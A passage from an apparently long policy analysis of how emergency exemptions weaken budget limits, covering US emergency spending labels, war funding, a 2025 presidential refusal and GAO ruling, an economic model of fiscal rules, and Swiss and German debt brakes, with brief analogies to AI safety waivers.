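| US Marshals Service | Holding federal prisoners | 250 |
| NASA | Construction, environmental compliance and restoration | 250 |
| National Science Foundation | Research equipment and facilities | 234 |
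| US Marshals Service | Salaries and expenses | 163 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Procurement and construction | 100 |
| International Trade Administration | Routine operations | 50 |
| Economic development programmes | Assistance | 30 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Operations and administration | 20 |

These items total about $9.9 billion, four-fifths of it for rental assistance. Most of them seem unlikely to pass the five-part test. For example, the government employed drug agents and marshals long before 2024 and expected to keep paying them.

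Emergency housing money has also grown. The same department received emergency money in every year from 1991 to 1999, usually for assisted housing or community development, and CBO's figures add up to about $3.3 billion. The single item for rental assistance in 2024 was more than twice that nine-year total, before adjusting for inflation.

### The 2023 side deal

Much of this relabelling came from a political deal. In 2023 President Joe Biden and the Republican speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, agreed on the Fiscal Responsibility Act's two years of caps in return for an increase in the government's borrowing limit. They also agreed, outside the law's text, to let Congress spend more on ordinary non-defence programmes than the caps seemed to allow.

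The negotiators planned to make room for spending under the cap in two main ways. Congress would cancel money it had already approved, including funds for the tax agency, and count the savings against the new spending. It would also label some ordinary costs as emergencies, and both parties knew this in advance. McCarthy could then point to a low cap, while Democrats could protect programmes that the cap would otherwise have squeezed.

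The items on Cato's 2024 list are the sort of spending such a deal would produce, though Lett doesn't trace them to it. The deal also depended on later presidents agreeing to designate the money as emergency spending, and in 2025 President Donald Trump refused to designate some of it.

#### What the exemption did to the savings

CBO had projected that the 2023 law would reduce deficits by $182 billion over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, mostly through the caps. In the same period, the Cato Institute reports, Congress passed two supplementals totaling $206 billion for disaster relief and for aid to Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. It also added more than $138 billion of emergency money to the regular bills. Lett concludes that this spending, $344 billion in all, more than offset the savings.

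The comparison is inexact. The $182 billion is a reduction in deficits, while the $344 billion is permission to spend, which agencies may take years to use. CBO also assumes in its projections that emergency spending will continue and grow with inflation, a practice that Lett criticises elsewhere in the paper. If CBO measured the savings against such a projection, emergency spending at the expected level would not have reduced the savings.

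Fiscal 2023 began eight months before the caps became law, so nobody used the emergency label in that year's regular bills to get around them. Most of the $206 billion went to real disasters and wars, although the war in Ukraine had been going on since early 2022 and was no longer sudden.

The $138 billion in the regular bills is the better place to look for drift, but nobody has published a breakdown. Lett says the money was "primarily" for routine operations, which would mean more than $69 billion, or about 38 per cent of the projected savings. The itemised examples from 2024 add up to only $9.9 billion, or about 5 per cent. The true share could be as high as 76 per cent if the whole $138 billion was routine. Relabelling probably undid a substantial part of the caps, but the published figures don't show how much.

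### Emergencies that do not end

A need can start as a real emergency and stop being one while the exemption continues. War spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is by far the largest case. According to the Cato Institute, about $2 trillion went through two categories, Overseas Contingency Operations and the Global War on Terrorism. This was nearly a third of the discretionary emergency funding in Cato's data.

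In the earlier wars in Korea and Vietnam, by contrast, Congress used emergency supplementals at the outset, when the Pentagon couldn't have planned for the cost. Once a war was under way, Congress usually moved the spending into the regular defence budget, where it had to compete with everything else the military wanted.

After 2001 Congress kept war money separate from the regular budget. From fiscal 2001 to 2023, money outside the regular budget averaged 18 per cent of the Pentagon's total budget authority. Lett argues that some of it paid for things the regular budget could reasonably have covered, and that the categories therefore became a way to add to defence spending without breaking the caps. Lett quotes a 2017 GAO report, which found that poor criteria for what belonged in the war account had "hindered" officials in setting priorities.

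The practice had a smaller precedent in Bosnia, where the United States sent peacekeepers in the 1990s. Congress gave the mission emergency money in 1997 and again for 1999, when the mission received most of the emergency money for overseas operations. Hays and Davis note that it can be hard to tell in advance how long such a mission will last or what it will cost. That is a good argument for using the label in the first year, but it weakens every year after that because the Pentagon can plan from the previous year's costs.

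Some of the $2 trillion fit the emergency label, because the 2001 attacks created a sudden need for money. But if the practice in Korea and Vietnam is the standard, the label should have applied only for the first year or two of each war, and most of the money probably came later. The separate war category of 2011 made it easier to avoid the question of whether the label still fit, since supporters no longer had to call a war in its tenth year an emergency.

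The Biden administration stopped using the war account in 2021, and the Trump administration had not brought it back when Lett wrote. By 2021 the exemption had lasted two decades, even though Congress passed new spending bills each year and could have moved the money into the regular budget at any point.

An AI safety waiver would probably be most exposed to this form of drift. A hospital or police force that started using an unchecked system in a crisis would build its work around the system, which would become harder to switch off each month, whether or not the crisis was over.

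### The 2026 request

The Associated Press' *White House seeks $87.6B from Congress for Iran war costs* (2026) breaks down the supplemental that the Trump administration requested on 24 June. The largest parts of the Pentagon's $67 billion were $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operating costs and $12.1 billion for classified programmes. The article doesn't say whether the money would have carried the emergency label.

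Some of the money in the request was clearly linked to a sudden event, such as the funds to replace weapons used in the war and the $1.4 billion for the Ebola outbreak. Other items seem less connected to an emergency, like the money for Alaskan fisheries in the Sandy bill. The request included $1 billion to rebuild Penn Station in New York, the home state of the Democratic leaders in both chambers, and $500 million for restoration and construction in and around Washington. It also proposed policy changes on hemp, renewable fuels and investment in Venezuela.

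Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, similarly complained that tens of billions in the military part would go to "unrelated Pentagon priorities" that belonged in the regular bills. The House Republicans in charge of defence spending replied that the request reflected the need to maintain the country's military strength. That may be true, but the regular defence budget serves the same purpose.

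The farm aid came to $11.1 billion, of which $1.1 billion was for Florida growers who had lost crops in winter storms and $10 billion was general economic assistance. Farmers were struggling under Trump's tariffs at the time, so much of this money resembled the 1999 payments for lost markets. In both cases, the government's own trade policy was among the causes of farmers' difficulties.

Congress never passed the request as a supplemental. House Republicans turned instead to the $95 billion reconciliation package, which had $60 billion for the Pentagon, $13 billion for other national security needs and $12 billion for farmers, according to the Associated Press' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026). The remaining $10 billion was for changes to voting law, which were not among the items reported in June, and none of the four categories was for Ebola or Penn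 Station.

Dropping the supplemental didn't remove unrelated items or produce savings to pay for the package. Some conservatives were wary of the plan because it had no offsetting cuts.

The Senate had still not acted on the plan when Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in the November elections. By then the discussion had moved to Trump's separate, much larger request for $350 billion in extra defence money.

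Senate majority leader John Thune said on 18 November that he did not yet know whether his party had the votes for it (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chairman of the House Budget Committee, warned that the House would reject a Senate package without spending cuts. Rosenberg (2026) judged a further reconciliation bill "increasingly unlikely" in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*.

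In December the war money became part of the talks on keeping the government open. Two Democratic senators, Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine, drafted a proposal to give the Pentagon billions of dollars to restock its weapons, but bar the government from using the new funds for offensive operations against Iran until Congress authorised those operations. Rainey reported that Thune was open to a compromise, but that Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, would not support any funding bill that limited the president's ability to act in Iran.

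The senators argued about whether to continue the war and hardly discussed whether its costs counted as an emergency. As of 4 December, more than five months after the White House requested the money, Congress had not approved it. *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) reports that limits on war funding were still the biggest obstacle to a deal, with a week left before the government's funding ran out.

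## Why have the checks on the label been weak?

Members of Congress who want to spend above a limit apply the emergency label themselves, and the president who confirms it usually wants at least some of the same spending. The people who will later repay the debt have no say in the decision.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides whether spending has broken the caps, as the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* explains, and it also advises the president on emergency designations. On 24 March 2025 its director, Russell Vought, advised President Trump to designate about $9.4 billion in that year's spending law as emergency money. Eight days later Vought signed the *OMB Final Sequestration Report to the President and Congress* (2025), which found that appropriations were within the limits. By the Congressional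 Budget Office's estimates, the law's ordinary non-defence money was only about $2.7 billion below its cap, so the $9.4 billion would have broken the cap without the emergency label. Vought did nothing irregular, because the law gives OMB both jobs.

The opposition party has a reason to object, and any senator can force a vote in which the label needs 60 votes to survive. But opposition members also have programmes to protect and represent states that suffer disasters, so they may prefer to accept the majority's labels in return for their own, as both parties did in the 2023 side deal.

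### Nobody rules on the definition

No official has the job of deciding whether labelled spending passes the five-part test. In the 2025 law, Congress didn't have to apply the test either. The law mostly continued the previous year's funding, and section 1110(a) kept the emergency label on money that had carried it in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). Congress had already paid for the same things for a year, so the need for them could hardly be sudden or unforeseen.

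Courts are unlikely to check the emergency label, because federal judges generally turn away people whose only complaint is that the government is misusing their taxes. An AI waiver may be easier to challenge, since someone harmed by an untested system has a complaint of their own.

### The cost comes later

Congress can borrow for an emergency without raising taxes or cutting other spending. Unlike the Swiss and German rules, US law does not generally require it to make up the money afterwards. Borrowing is a sensible way to pay for a sudden large cost because it avoids a sharp tax rise during a crisis, but Congress can borrow just as easily for routine costs it has labelled as emergencies.

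The cost of emergency spending may fall due after the politicians who approved it have left office. The Cato Institute cites CBO projections that federal debt will pass its Second World War record of 106 per cent of national income by 2027 and 170 per cent by the 2050s, even without another war, pandemic or recession. At a Cato briefing, Rachel Snyderman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, warned that heavy debt could leave the government less able to respond to the next pandemic.

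One-off sums can also make later spending look smaller than it is. CBO's baseline, its projection of the budget under current law, generally carries emergency money forward and raises it with inflation, under section 257 of the Deficit Control Act. If Congress spent $10 billion on a flood and inflation were 2 per cent, the baseline would include about $112 billion over the next ten years, even though the flood was over. If Congress then spent $6 billion on emergencies the following year, it could claim a saving of about $4 billion. This probably matters less than the other causes, because the baseline doesn't provide any money and Congress still has to obey budget limits.

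### Crisis bills are hard to oppose

A vote against a hurricane bill looks like a vote against hurricane victims, whatever else the bill contains. Steve Ellis, president of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, said at the same briefing that emergency legislation "catches freeloaders", because interest groups add their own requests once they see a bill advancing.

A deadline can have the same effect as a disaster. The House took up the 2025 spending law the day after it was introduced, considered no amendments and passed it by 217 votes to 213. The Senate passed it three days later, on the last day of existing funding. Members who objected to emergency labels on salaries had to weigh their objection against the risk of a government shutdown.

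### When only the claimant knows how bad the crisis is

Economists describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos set out the standard model in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). The paper is mainly about people tempted to save too little, but the mathematics also fits a government tempted to overspend.

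In the model, a government divides a fixed sum between spending now, *g*, and saving for later, *k*. Society values the result at θU(*g*) + W(*k*), where U and W are the benefits of present and future spending and θ measures how badly the country needs money this year. The government instead maximises θU(*g*) + βW(*k*), with β below 1, so it gives the future too little weight. A party that expects to lose the next election might behave this way.

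Only the government observes θ. Society must decide in advance which amounts to allow, and it can't make the allowed amount depend on the true θ because it has no way to check.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos prove that the best rule is a ceiling, provided that the likelihood of crises does not fall too steeply as they become more severe. Below the ceiling the government spends as it likes. At or above some severity θ*, it always spends the same amount, however bad the crisis is. The threshold satisfies a simple equation:

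average θ among all cases at or above θ* = θ*/β

The ceiling is therefore the right amount for the average case it restrains. Society could also discourage high spending by making the government waste some of the money, but this isn't worth doing under the same condition.

Suppose the government has $100 billion to divide, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, β is 0.8, and both benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. Then θ* is 1 and the ceiling is $55.6 billion.

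| Severity (θ) | Right amount to spend now ($ billion) | What the government would choose | Spending under the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The ceiling lets the government overspend in mild years and leaves the worst crisis $4.4 billion short. Letting the government spend $60 billion whenever it declares that θ is 1.5 would cover the shortfall, but nobody could contradict a false declaration. A government that values the future at 80 per cent would prefer $60 billion to the $55.6 billion ceiling whenever θ is above about 1.1. It would therefore make the declaration in about 40 per cent of years, including years when the right amount was about $52 billion.

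The rule should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. If β were 0.5, the best ceiling would be $50 billion and the government would spend exactly that every year, leaving no flexibility.

#### Adding checks and penalties

Marina Halac and Pierre Yared have extended this model in several papers. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (2014) covers crises that tend to last, so that a severe shock this year makes a severe one next year more likely. The best rule then depends on past shocks, with looser discipline after high shocks and tighter discipline after low ones. The rule that is best at the outset isn't the one the government would choose again later, so the government is always tempted to rewrite it.

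*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (2022) models a government that can break its fiscal rule and a society that can impose only limited penalties. Under a similar condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and extreme crises are rare enough, the best rule lets the government break the limit in those crises and accept the penalty. A US president and Congress who agree on the emergency label face no such penalty.

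*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020) models a case closer to an emergency exception, in which someone can check the claim at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a ceiling with an escape clause. The claimant either stays below the ceiling or asks for a check and, if the claim proves true, gets the amount that the crisis justifies.

This version probably fits the budget record better than the original model. Congress has overclaimed much as the original model predicts, but often without any private knowledge to exploit. Anyone could see that marshals' salaries were not a sudden need. Checking such claims would have been easy, but the law gave nobody the job. AI waivers may be closer to the original model, because an agency that wants to use an unchecked system may know much more than outsiders about the attack it faces or how well the system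 works.

### The refusal of March 2025

The president's power to withhold the second designation is supposed to restrain Congress. In 2025, Trump designated 16 appropriations but refused to designate another 11, worth nearly $3 billion (*Message to the Congress on Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement*, Trump 2025). He said Congress had "improperly designated" the 11 under the 2023 side deal "to evade the spending caps".

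The list that the White House (2025) attached does not seem to come from a test for emergencies. Trump accepted the label for the salaries of drug agents and marshals, the detention of federal prisoners, two NASA accounts and rental assistance. At their 2024 levels, these items total about $9.4 billion, roughly what remained of the law's $12.4 billion after he refused the other 11.

The refused money included the National Science Foundation's whole budget for major construction. Zhang, writing for the science policy news service FYI, put the loss at $234 million, or 2.6 per cent of the agency's budget. According to *Senator Murray Statement on Trump's Sweeping New Illegal Cuts*, the money would have supported a computing centre in Texas for AI research and new infrastructure in Antarctica.

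Laboratories and salaries have an equal claim to the emergency label. E&E News' *Millions in science funding in limbo after Trump's rejection* reports that the administration was already cutting money and staff at the science foundation and at the weather and oceans agency, which lost $100 million. Trump seems to have kept the label where he wanted the spending. In his advice to Trump, Vought wrote, "None of the spending is truly for emergency needs." He may have meant only the 11 refused accounts, but if he meant all 27, he was advising the president to label 16 of them emergencies while believing they were not.

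#### All or none

Three days later the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Patty Murray, objected that the president couldn't pick and choose. Their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) quotes the condition Congress had attached to the money, which made each labelled amount available "only if the President subsequently so designates all such amounts". They read this to mean that the president had to designate all the amounts or none, and said that administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had read it the same way. For example, Biden (2024), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Designation of Emergency Funding*, had designated everything Congress labelled in that April's supplemental.

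Collins and Murray added that the White House could have asked for changes before the law passed. They warned that a partial designation put the accepted money in doubt, including $8 billion of housing assistance. Other Republicans welcomed the refusal. Jodey Arrington, the House Budget chairman, said Congress often used emergency labels to hide extra spending, according to The Hill's *Senate Republican chair challenges Trump over emergency funding move*.

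The all-or-none condition protects Congress from a president who wants to cancel only the programmes he dislikes, but it also makes the president's check much weaker. To stop $3 billion of doubtful spending lawfully, Trump would have had to give up the other $9.4 billion, most of it for helping people pay their rent. Congress can therefore protect a weak claim by putting it in the same bill as money the president needs. An AI law that made an official approve waivers as a batch would create the same opportunity to protect weak waivers.

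### GAO's ruling

GAO ruled on the dispute on 17 November 2026, at the request of members of Congress. It held that because Trump had designated only some of the labelled money, his designation had released none of it. GAO therefore found that the Justice Department, the housing department and NASA had broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money before it is legally available.

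OMB had taken the opposite view. Vought told Trump in March 2025 that the designated funds would be "immediately available" as soon as the message reached Congress, with no further congressional action. On that reading, each designation releases its own account, and a refusal affects only the money refused. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025* also treated only the refused $3 billion as unavailable, though it was estimating totals, not ruling on the law. OMB also gave GAO its legal views before the decision. The Justice Department and NASA left the answer to OMB, and the housing department had not replied.

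GAO's reading seems stronger than OMB's, though the text gives OMB's some support. The condition begins with "each amount", and the cap law has Congress apply the label account by account. But if a designation could release one account at a time, the word "all" would add almost nothing. Moreover, the cap law governs when the cap rises, while the condition in the spending law governs when agencies may use the money.

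The ruling came more than 13 months after fiscal 2025 ended, and the three agencies had already used the funds. GAO can't force an agency to follow its decisions, and Vought had called those decisions "non-events with no consequence" in 2025, as Korte (2025) reported in *White House Memo on EV Grants Sets Up Fight Over Spending Power*. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), a law review essay published four months before the ruling, found that congressional appropriators had stayed largely passive after GAO identified other violations.

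In this case neither branch had much reason to act on the strict reading. The White House wanted to spend the $9.4 billion, and the senators who objected had wanted all $12.4 billion spent. GAO did not have to decide whether rent or salaries were an emergency, because it was considering only whether the money was available. The definition of an emergency therefore went untested in the two branches' most public fight over the label in years.

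### Were the limits unrealistic?

A rival explanation that puts less weight on abuse is that Congress set caps too low and underfunded disaster accounts, then used the emergency label for costs it was always going to pay.

The case is strongest for disasters. The separate cap adjustment for disaster relief has a ceiling, which CBO put at $22.9 billion for 2025, and Congress used all of it. The ceiling was the sum of two parts:

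- $13.6 billion, the average disaster relief funding of the previous ten years, leaving out the highest and lowest years
- $9.3 billion, equal to 5 per cent of the emergency money provided over those years under the main disaster law, the Stafford Act

The second figure implies about $186 billion of emergency money over the decade, or $18.6 billion a year. Adding the $13.6 billion gives an average of about $32 billion a year for disasters, well above the ceiling. The pandemic may have inflated this average, but it suggests that the disaster category is too small to cover even an average year's costs. Congress then has to use the emergency label or cut something else. Only a twentieth of the emergency money counts towards future ceilings, so paying for disasters under the emergency label does little to raise those ceilings.

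AI regulators could create a similar problem without acting in bad faith. If an agency had too few staff to check systems on time, companies and hospitals would ask for emergency waivers to avoid the wait.

The explanation is weaker for the routine costs of 2024 and 2025. The $12.4 billion was only 1.7 per cent of the $710.7 billion non-defence cap, so negotiators could have covered it by setting the cap slightly higher. The 2023 side deal may have been a reasonable compromise, but the negotiators set a cap they already planned to exceed, which is hard to distinguish from what critics call abuse.

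Low caps explain even less of the war spending. There were no statutory caps from fiscal 2003 to 2011, yet Congress still kept most of the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan outside the regular defence budget. The budget levels it set for itself still applied, but it could have raised them by a simple majority.

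## How have Switzerland, Germany and the European Union limited emergency borrowing?

Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, like the United States, let governments exceed their budget limits in a crisis, but each adds a safeguard that US law lacks. Switzerland requires its government to repay the money by a deadline. Germany also requires repayment, and its Constitutional Court can strike down borrowing that fails the test for an emergency. National governments in the EU need permission from its institutions, which expires.

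### Switzerland's repayment account

Swiss voters approved a constitutional "debt brake" in 2001. It sets a yearly ceiling on federal spending, based on expected receipts and adjusted for the state of the economy, so the government may run a deficit in a weak year and must run a surplus in a strong one. According to *Debt brake*, a Library of Congress report, Parliament can raise the ceiling in extraordinary circumstances if more than half of all members in each chamber agree. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

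The Financial Budget Act, an ordinary law, also requires extraordinary spending to be at least 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, or about CHF 420 million at 2024 spending levels. Such a minimum would rule out most of the small salary and equipment items that the US Congress has labelled as emergencies.

Two accounts track spending afterwards. The compensation account records whether ordinary spending stayed under the ceiling, and the government must make up any shortfall in later years. This duty did not at first cover extraordinary spending, so in 2010 Parliament added the amortisation account, which records extraordinary spending and receipts. The government normally has six years to clear a shortfall in that account by spending less than the ceiling would otherwise allow.

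#### The pandemic debt

Switzerland's pandemic spending was too large to pay off on that six-year timetable. The government made CHF 30 billion available very quickly, according to The Local, an English-language news site. At the end of 2023 the amortisation account was CHF 27.2 billion short. Clearing the shortfall in six years would have taken about CHF 4.5 billion a year, or more than 5 per cent of federal spending.

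Parliament had already moved the deadline for repaying the pandemic debt to 2035 in 2022, with a possible extension to 2039, and let the government use any surpluses in the ordinary budget instead of forcing cuts. Parliament could do this by amending the Financial Budget Act, which sets the repayment period. The debt brake itself is in the constitution, which only a referendum can change.

Repayment was slow in 2024. The Federal Finance Administration reports that the ordinary budget ended with a surplus of CHF 817 million, in a year when the weak economy would have permitted a deficit of CHF 504 million. The result was therefore about CHF 1.32 billion better than the rule required. Extraordinary spending exceeded extraordinary receipts by CHF 897 million, which left CHF 424 million to go towards the pandemic debt. The administration's accounts show the shortfall falling by that amount, to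 CHF 26.8 billion. At that rate, repayment would take 63 years. Meeting the 2035 deadline would take an average of about CHF 2.4 billion a year.

New extraordinary spending was therefore using up most of the money available to repay debt from earlier extraordinary spending. Le News' *Swiss government approves blow out budget for 2024* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the government planned a deficit of CHF 6.7 billion for 2024 but counted only CHF 0.5 billion of it as ordinary, which satisfied the debt brake. The final budget reduced the extraordinary part to about CHF 2.1 billion, and the actual figure was lower.

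Frank Marty of the business federation economiesuisse worried that politicians would stretch the exception to causes such as climate change, according to Swissinfo's *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake*. So far the exception seems to be shrinking. The 2026 budget treats CHF 470 million of the cost of supporting refugees from Ukraine as extraordinary, but the full cost moves into the ordinary budget in 2027. The Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* projects no extraordinary needs that year, for the first time in seven years. The US Congress took two decades to move its war spending into the ordinary budget. The Swiss duty to repay extraordinary spending may partly explain the difference, because the government must still find the money later.

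Critics such as Alliance Sud, a Swiss advocacy group, think the system is too strict. Alliance Sud complains that in the 2000s and 2010s the rules forced the government to reduce debt when it could have saved money for leaner times. At the end of 2024, the compensation account held a credit of CHF 20 billion from past surpluses. Setting this credit against the pandemic debt would have left only about CHF 6.7 billion to repay, but parliament kept the two accounts separate.

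Swiss courts cannot enforce these rules against parliament, because the constitution requires judges to apply federal laws even if they think those laws are unconstitutional. The safeguard therefore depends on parliament keeping to a deadline it has already moved once.

### Germany's emergency clause

Germany adopted its own debt brake in 2009. The constitution limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national income a year, adjusted for recessions and booms. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can exceed the limit for a natural disaster or an "unusual emergency situation" that is beyond the government's control and substantially harms public finances. A majority of all its members must vote for this and adopt a repayment plan at the same time.

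The Federal Constitutional Court set out how it would police the clause when it ruled on pandemic borrowing in 2023. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) reviews some conditions much more closely than others:

| Question | How closely the Court checks |
|---|---|
| Was there a disaster or unusual emergency beyond the state's control? | Fully |
| Did it do substantial harm to public finances? | Checks that the extra need was significant, but leaves the threshold to parliament |
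| Does the borrowing serve to overcome or prevent the crisis? | Checks that parliament's reasons are plausible and tenable |
| Was the borrowing necessary, or was the amount proportionate? | Not at all |
| Is the repayment period appropriate? | Leaves parliament leeway |
| Did the borrowing take place in the year parliament approved it for? | Strictly, with no leeway for parliament |

The first condition is stricter than the American definition of "unanticipated". The Court excludes crises that were long foreseeable or that the state caused, so a German government can't benefit from having failed to plan. Ordinary recessions don't count either, because the debt brake already adjusts for them.

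#### The 60 billion euros

In April 2021 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year and raised permitted borrowing from about €180 billion to €240 billion. The government did not need the extra €60 billion. A new coalition took office in December, and in early 2022 parliament retroactively amended the 2021 budget to move the unused borrowing rights into the Energy and Climate Fund. The fund could then borrow the money in later years, and it would not count against those years' limits.

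The government argued that the pandemic had caused firms to cancel investments, and that public money for energy efficiency, clean transport and similar projects would help the economy recover. After 197 opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the law, the Court declared it void for three reasons. Each reason was sufficient by itself, according to the Court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023).

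The first reason was that parliament had not shown how the spending would help to overcome the pandemic. The constitution doesn't mention such a link, but the Court inferred it from the clause's role as an exception. Without this requirement, a government could use a real emergency to pay for general policies because the suspension of the debt brake offered "a favourable opportunity".

The Court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency and that indirect economic damage could justify borrowing. But parliament's leeway narrows over time, because it has longer to think and can see which measures have worked. By early 2022, almost two years into the pandemic, parliament had not explained why the €60 billion had gone unused or what the fund had achieved with earlier pandemic money. The fund also dated from 2010 and was running programmes designed before the pandemic.

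In this part of the ruling, the Court considers whether a package of measures is suitable as a whole and doesn't examine each item, so an unrelated item in a genuine crisis package might still be allowed.

The second reason was that parliament must declare an emergency separately for each year, and permission to borrow lapses at the end of the year it was given for. Otherwise a government could get approval for far more borrowing than it needed in a crisis year and save the rest for years when the normal limit applied. If the crisis continues, parliament can declare another emergency, but it must justify the new borrowing in more detail each time.

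Finally, parliament had adopted the amendment after the 2021 budget year ended, although a budget is supposed to guide spending in advance.

#### After the ruling

The climate fund lost the €60 billion, and the government had to find another way to pay for its commitments. The Court undid the misuse of an emergency exception without deciding what the money should have paid for instead. But it ruled 21 months after the law was signed, and in 2022 it had refused to block the money while the case was pending. The ruling also depended on at least a quarter of the Bundestag's members bringing the case. The 197 challengers, all from the conservative CDU/CSU group, made up about 27 per cent.

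The government then used the emergency clause again for 2023, the fourth year in a row. Parliament cited Russia's war against Ukraine and the floods of summer 2021, according to *Tilgung von Notlagenkrediten durch den Bund* (2024), a paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Rebuilding after a flood takes years, but by 2023 much of the cost was predictable.

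Some German states had also tried to keep unused emergency borrowing. Saxony's finance ministry wanted to set aside €381 million of it for use until 2030, the state's audit office, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, reports in *Staatsschulden des Landes und die Entscheidung vom BVerfG* (2024). The office also found that Saxony had borrowed €744 million in 2021 and 2022 without the yearly declarations that the Court's reasoning requires.

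### How firm is the duty to repay?

Germany's federal government will repay its 2020–2022 emergency loans in 31 equal annual instalments from 2028 to 2058. Most of the politicians who approved the borrowing will have left office long before the final payment.

This schedule replaced earlier plans for the 2020 and 2021 loans, and parliament may be able to change it again. The research service found that legal scholars generally agree that parliament can amend a repayment plan, for example if it chose a faster pace than the constitution requires or if the crisis turns out to be worse than expected. Some scholars think this takes a majority of all members.

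A fixed deadline is harder to avoid, but leaves room to delay within it. Saxony's constitution requires the state to repay emergency loans within eight years. Under the original plan, it would have paid one-sixth a year after two years without payments. In the budget for 2025 and 2026, the state government proposed a new schedule, which the Sächsischer Rechnungshof (2025) sets out:

| Year | Proposed repayment (€ million) |
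|---|---|
| 2025 | 114.5 |
| 2026 | 114.5 |
| 2027 | 487.4 |
| 2028 | 487.4 |
| 2029 | 487.4 |
| 2030 | 406.2 |

Payments in the first two years would cover only 11 per cent of the total, compared with a third if all payments were equal. The government would still formally meet the deadline, but most of the money would have to come from budgets after 2026.

Repaying emergency loans also doesn't necessarily reduce total debt if the government can borrow elsewhere. Germany can pay every instalment on its pandemic loans from 2028 and still owe more at the end of each year. The federal auditors expect federal debt to reach €2.7 trillion by 2029 (*Bemerkungen 2025 zur Haushalts- und Wirtschaftsführung des Bundes*, 2025). Similarly, an AI law could require companies to complete postponed tests later, but the backlog could still grow if they could keep postponing new ones.

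### Germany rewrites the rule

Disagreement over the debt brake helped bring down Germany's governing coalition in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. In March 2025 the Bundestag voted 513 to 207 to change the constitution, reaching the required two-thirds majority, Courthouse News reported. The outgoing parliament held the vote because the parties behind the change would not have had two-thirds of the seats in the newly elected one.

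The change exempts from the borrowing limit any combined spending above 1 per cent of national income on defence, civil protection, intelligence, computer security and aid to countries under illegal attack. It also lets the federal government borrow up to €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate projects. The states, which previously could take on no new debt in normal times, may now together borrow up to 0.35 per cent of national income a year.

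The defence exemption is permanent and has no limit on the amount borrowed. The government can use it without declaring an emergency or adopting a repayment plan. The table shows how much of the core federal budget's borrowing the government planned to put under the exemption, as of September 2025. The figures come from *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026* (2025), a report by the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office.

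| Year | Planned borrowing (€ billion) | Under the exemption (€ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 81.8 | 32.1 | 39% |
| 2026 | 89.9 | 54.3 | 60% |
| 2027 | 88.1 | 64.2 | 73% |
| 2028 | 116.5 | 107.2 | 92% |
| 2029 | 126.9 | 122.1 | 96% |

New borrowing over the five years, including the special funds for the armed forces and infrastructure, would reach €851 billion. Federal debt would grow by 45 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the previous five years, four of which were emergency years. The auditors conclude that the debt brake can no longer effectively limit federal borrowing.

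They also found early signs that ordinary costs were being moved into the exempt category. In the 2026 budget the government moved €1.8 billion of spending on railways and motorways from the transport ministry to the defence ministry, which made it eligible for the exemption. The research ministry counted almost €1 billion of grants as protecting federal computer systems, though it had already been funding the same topics, including AI and quantum technology. Such moves free room for other spending under the limit, just as an emergency label does in the United States.

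The infrastructure fund has a similar weakness. It may pay only for "additional" investment, but investment counts as additional under the constitution if the ordinary budget contains an "appropriate" share of investment (English text published by Legislationline). The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, warned that the bill setting up the fund left too much room for interpretation.

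Politicians probably changed the rule partly because the Court had made the emergency clause so hard to stretch. But the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection would have pushed defence spending up anyway, and no government could plausibly have called decades of rearmament an emergency. Changing the constitution also took an open vote and the support of several parties, which is much harder than labelling a spending bill an emergency measure.

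The government appointed a commission to advise on further reform of the debt brake. Its members reportedly failed to agree, leaving the finance minister with three competing proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).

### The EU's escape clauses

EU countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of national income and their debts below 60 per cent, or bring them down towards those levels. In 2011 the EU added a general escape clause that lets all member states depart from the normal budget path during a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole Union, provided this doesn't endanger their finances in the medium term.

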